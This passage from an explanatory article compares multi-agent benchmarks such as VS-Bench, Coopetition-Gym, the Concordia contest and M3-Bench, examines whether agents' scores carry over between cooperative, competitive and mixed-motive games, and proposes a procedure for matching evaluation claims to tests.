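The other two suites contain only games their designers describe as mixed-motive, so they offer variety only within that group. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 25 teams built agents around the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B. The agents haggled over prices, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played short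 dilemmas on a reality show. Like Melting Pot, the contest had resident and visitor modes, and the organisers held back 14 scenarios for the final test.

The contest agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), and only five clearly beat a simple baseline called the "rational agent". Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development. The teams may have fitted their agents to the practice scenarios, just as researchers can fit a learning method to StarCraft maps.

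The contest organisers also labelled each game in advance with the skills it seemed to require. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in games that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Such labels are useful alongside reward classes because two games with the same kind of rewards can require different skills.

In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) arranged 24 games in four levels, from one-shot choices between two players to group games with hidden roles. They tested 11 language models and 50 people, and scored behaviour, stated reasoning and communication separately. At the hardest level, GPT-5 pro scored 82.2 for behaviour, 92.0 for reasoning and 66.8 for communication, an imbalance that payoffs alone would not reveal. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, also graded the reasoning, so the reasoning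 scores call for more caution than the behaviour scores.

| Suite | Size | Classes | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot 2.0 | Over 50 substrates, 250 scenarios | Common-reward, zero-sum and mostly mixed-motive | Trained agents |
| VS-Bench | 10 games | Common-reward, zero-sum, mixed-motive | 15 vision-language models, 26 people |
| Coopetition-Gym | 20 environments, 3 reward rules | Mixed-motive, each with a common-reward version | 16 learning methods |
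| Concordia contest | 5 types of game, 14 held-out scenarios | Mixed-motive | Agents from 25 teams |
| M3-Bench | 24 games | Mixed-motive | 11 language models, 50 people |

### Do scores in one class predict scores in another?

VS-Bench gives the most direct answer because the same models played all three kinds of game. Here are the five models with the highest overall scores. The first three score columns show averages for each kind of game, and the last three show scores for the individual mixed-motive games.

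| Model | Cooperative | Competitive | Mixed-motive | Coin Dilemma | Monster Hunt | Battle of the Colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.6 | 43.2 | 13.4 | −0.4 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.5 | 31.9 | 15.2 | −9.6 | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 27.0 | 25.0 | 7.3 | 0.7 | 17.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.4 | 33.0 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 19.9 | 2.5 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | −0.9 | 15.0 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 24.9 | 13.6 |

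A rank correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores order the models. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. Across all 15 models, the correlation is 0.66 between the competitive and mixed-motive averages, 0.52 between cooperative and competitive, and only 0.14 between cooperative and mixed-motive. These figures are rough. Eleven of the models averaged within two points of random play on the cooperative games, so their order there is largely noise.

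Within the mixed-motive group, a high score on one game also doesn't necessarily predict a high score on another. The rank correlation between Coin Dilemma and Battle of the Colors is 0.07. This is less surprising when the games are sorted by the tests used here. Coin Dilemma tempts each agent to gain at the other's expense. Monster Hunt is a stag hunt, so the agents share a favourite outcome. Battle of the Colors appears to be a version of Battle of the Sexes, in which each agent has a different favourite outcome. An average over all three mixed-motive games hides these differences.

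A low score in a dilemma may also have a different cause from a low score in a coordination game. Xu and colleagues found that o3 was good at collecting coins in Coin Dilemma but tended to act in its own interest. It also predicted the other agent's next action correctly 59.2% of the time, close to the best model's 63.0%. Prompting o3 to be cooperative or selfish markedly changed its behaviour and results in the dilemmas. So o3's score of −0.4 seems to reflect its aims more than a lack of skill, whereas a model that scores zero in Hanabi probably can't play it.

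Results on M3-Bench look more consistent. Among the 11 models, GPT-5.1 had the highest or joint-highest behaviour score at all four levels, and Mistral Large 3 had the lowest. But every level contains mixed-motive games, and the behaviour scores can combine payoffs with other measures such as cooperation rates, so M3-Bench is a weaker test of whether performance transfers between classes of game.

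For trained agents, Coopetition-Gym provides a cleaner comparison. Some of its methods train each agent independently, while others use information from all the agents during training but let each act alone afterwards. Switching between private and integrated rewards changed which type of method did better in 11 of the 20 environments. In the App Store environment, the best independent method led by 8.1% with private rewards, but trailed by 1.7% with integrated rewards and by 3.5% with a common reward.

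Changing the reward rule sometimes determined whether a method learned at all. In a six-agent environment based on the Apache web server project, three related methods failed numerically in all 13 runs under both the integrated and the cooperative rule. With private rewards, 35 of their 39 runs succeeded. A researcher who tried only one rule would have concluded, depending on the rule, that these methods don't work or that they are mostly reliable.

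Pant and Yu kept each method's settings fixed, so better tuning might remove some of these reversals. They also can't tell whether the failures come from reward sharing itself or from the larger reward values it produces. Their explanations are less settled than their counts because they give conflicting accounts of which kinds of environment favour centralised training.

### When testing in one class is enough

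A reasonable objection is that a method built for one class needs testing only in that class. QMIX, for example, can't run on a Prisoner's Dilemma with individual rewards, and nobody expects a poker program to share resources. Testing on irrelevant games also takes time away from more runs or harder tasks in the relevant class.

The objection is right about what a method has to do, but accepting it limits what a paper can claim about the method. Good results on varied common-reward tasks support the claim that a method finds good team policies, but not that it "promotes cooperation", if readers will take that to include cooperation between agents with something to gain by defecting.

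| Claim | Tests it needs |
|---|---|
| Finds good team policies | Several common-reward tasks that are hard for different reasons |
| Works with unfamiliar partners | The same tasks with held-out partners |
| Is hard to exploit | Two-player zero-sum games with trained exploiters |
| Cooperates despite temptation | Social dilemmas with T > R, in which agents keep their own rewards |
| Works in general-sum games | All four classes, plus a bargaining game |

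Methods that do well in one game can do badly in a slightly different one. DORA was superhuman in two-player Diplomacy but did badly when it played seven-player games with agents trained on human play, and methods that produced cooperation in ordinary social dilemmas often failed in bargaining games.

It is also useful to run one test outside the intended class, because an environment's class can change easily, for example when someone adds a progress reward for one agent or forgets to switch on a wrapper. Users need to know whether the method will then fail visibly or keep running and learn something harmful. A test on a single payoff table can often show this in minutes.

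### A procedure for choosing tests

1. Write the claim as one sentence that names the class of game and the kind of partner.
2. Write down what the method assumes about rewards, such as "all agents receive the same reward" or "all agents have the same favourite outcomes".
3. Choose several tasks that satisfy the assumption but are difficult for different reasons, such as a risky best equilibrium, rare rewards, hidden information or many agents. Fix the list before seeing any results.
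4. Run simple baselines, including blind agents that know only the time step. If they do as well as agents that can see, the task isn't testing how agents respond to what they observe.
5. If the claim covers new partners, keep some partners out of training.
6. Add at least one task where the assumption about rewards fails. The most informative choice is an environment already on the list with a different reward rule.
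7. For every task, report the class, the reward rule and the measure, and give raw returns next to any scaled scores.

Step 7 takes more care when agents' rewards differ. Gorsane and colleagues recommend summarising runs with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, and with confidence intervals calculated over all the tasks. They note that these tools suit common-reward games because there is only one return to track. With unequal rewards, researchers have to report the same summary for each agent as well as for the total.

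Suppose a method called Forecast, like Pareto Actor-Critic, has each agent assume that its partner will do whatever is best for the agent making the assumption. The draft abstract says that Forecast "improves cooperation between learning agents". Step 1 narrows this to: "In two-agent games with shared favourite outcomes, Forecast reaches the best outcome more often than independent learning, including with unfamiliar partners." The assumption in step 2 is that the game is no-conflict.

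The tests could then be:

| Test | Class | Reward rule | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game | Common-reward | Same reward for both | Number of runs that reach each equilibrium |
| Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 2) | No-conflict | Own reward | The same, plus each agent's return |
| Overcooked, three kitchens | Common-reward | Shared reward per soup | Soups delivered with training partners and with held-out partners |
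| Foraging, random starting positions | Common-reward | Sum of both agents' rewards | Total return, compared with blind agents |
| Foraging, same map and levels | Conflict, mixed-motive | Own share of each item | Each agent's return |
| Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0) | Conflict, social dilemma | Own reward | Number of runs in which both defect |

In the first two games the best outcomes are risky, so Forecast's optimism should help most there. Overcooked tests whether Forecast also works with new partners, and the first foraging task adds a larger map and rarer rewards. The last two tests break the assumption. Only the reward rule differs between the two foraging tasks, so a change in behaviour can't be due to the map. When the agents keep their own rewards, they may still collect everything, and the total return would then look perfect even if one agent took far more than before. The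 measure for that task is therefore each agent's return.

In Chicken, this optimism leads agents to defect. Suppose both agents defect in 19 of 20 runs. Suppose also that in the Climbing game, Forecast finds the best equilibrium in 18 of 20 runs and independent learning finds it in two. The narrower claim would still hold as far as the Climbing game can test it, but the paper would have to drop the claim that Forecast "improves cooperation between learning agents". The abstract could instead say that Forecast helps agents coordinate when they want the same outcome but leads to mutual defection in Chicken, where they want different outcomes.
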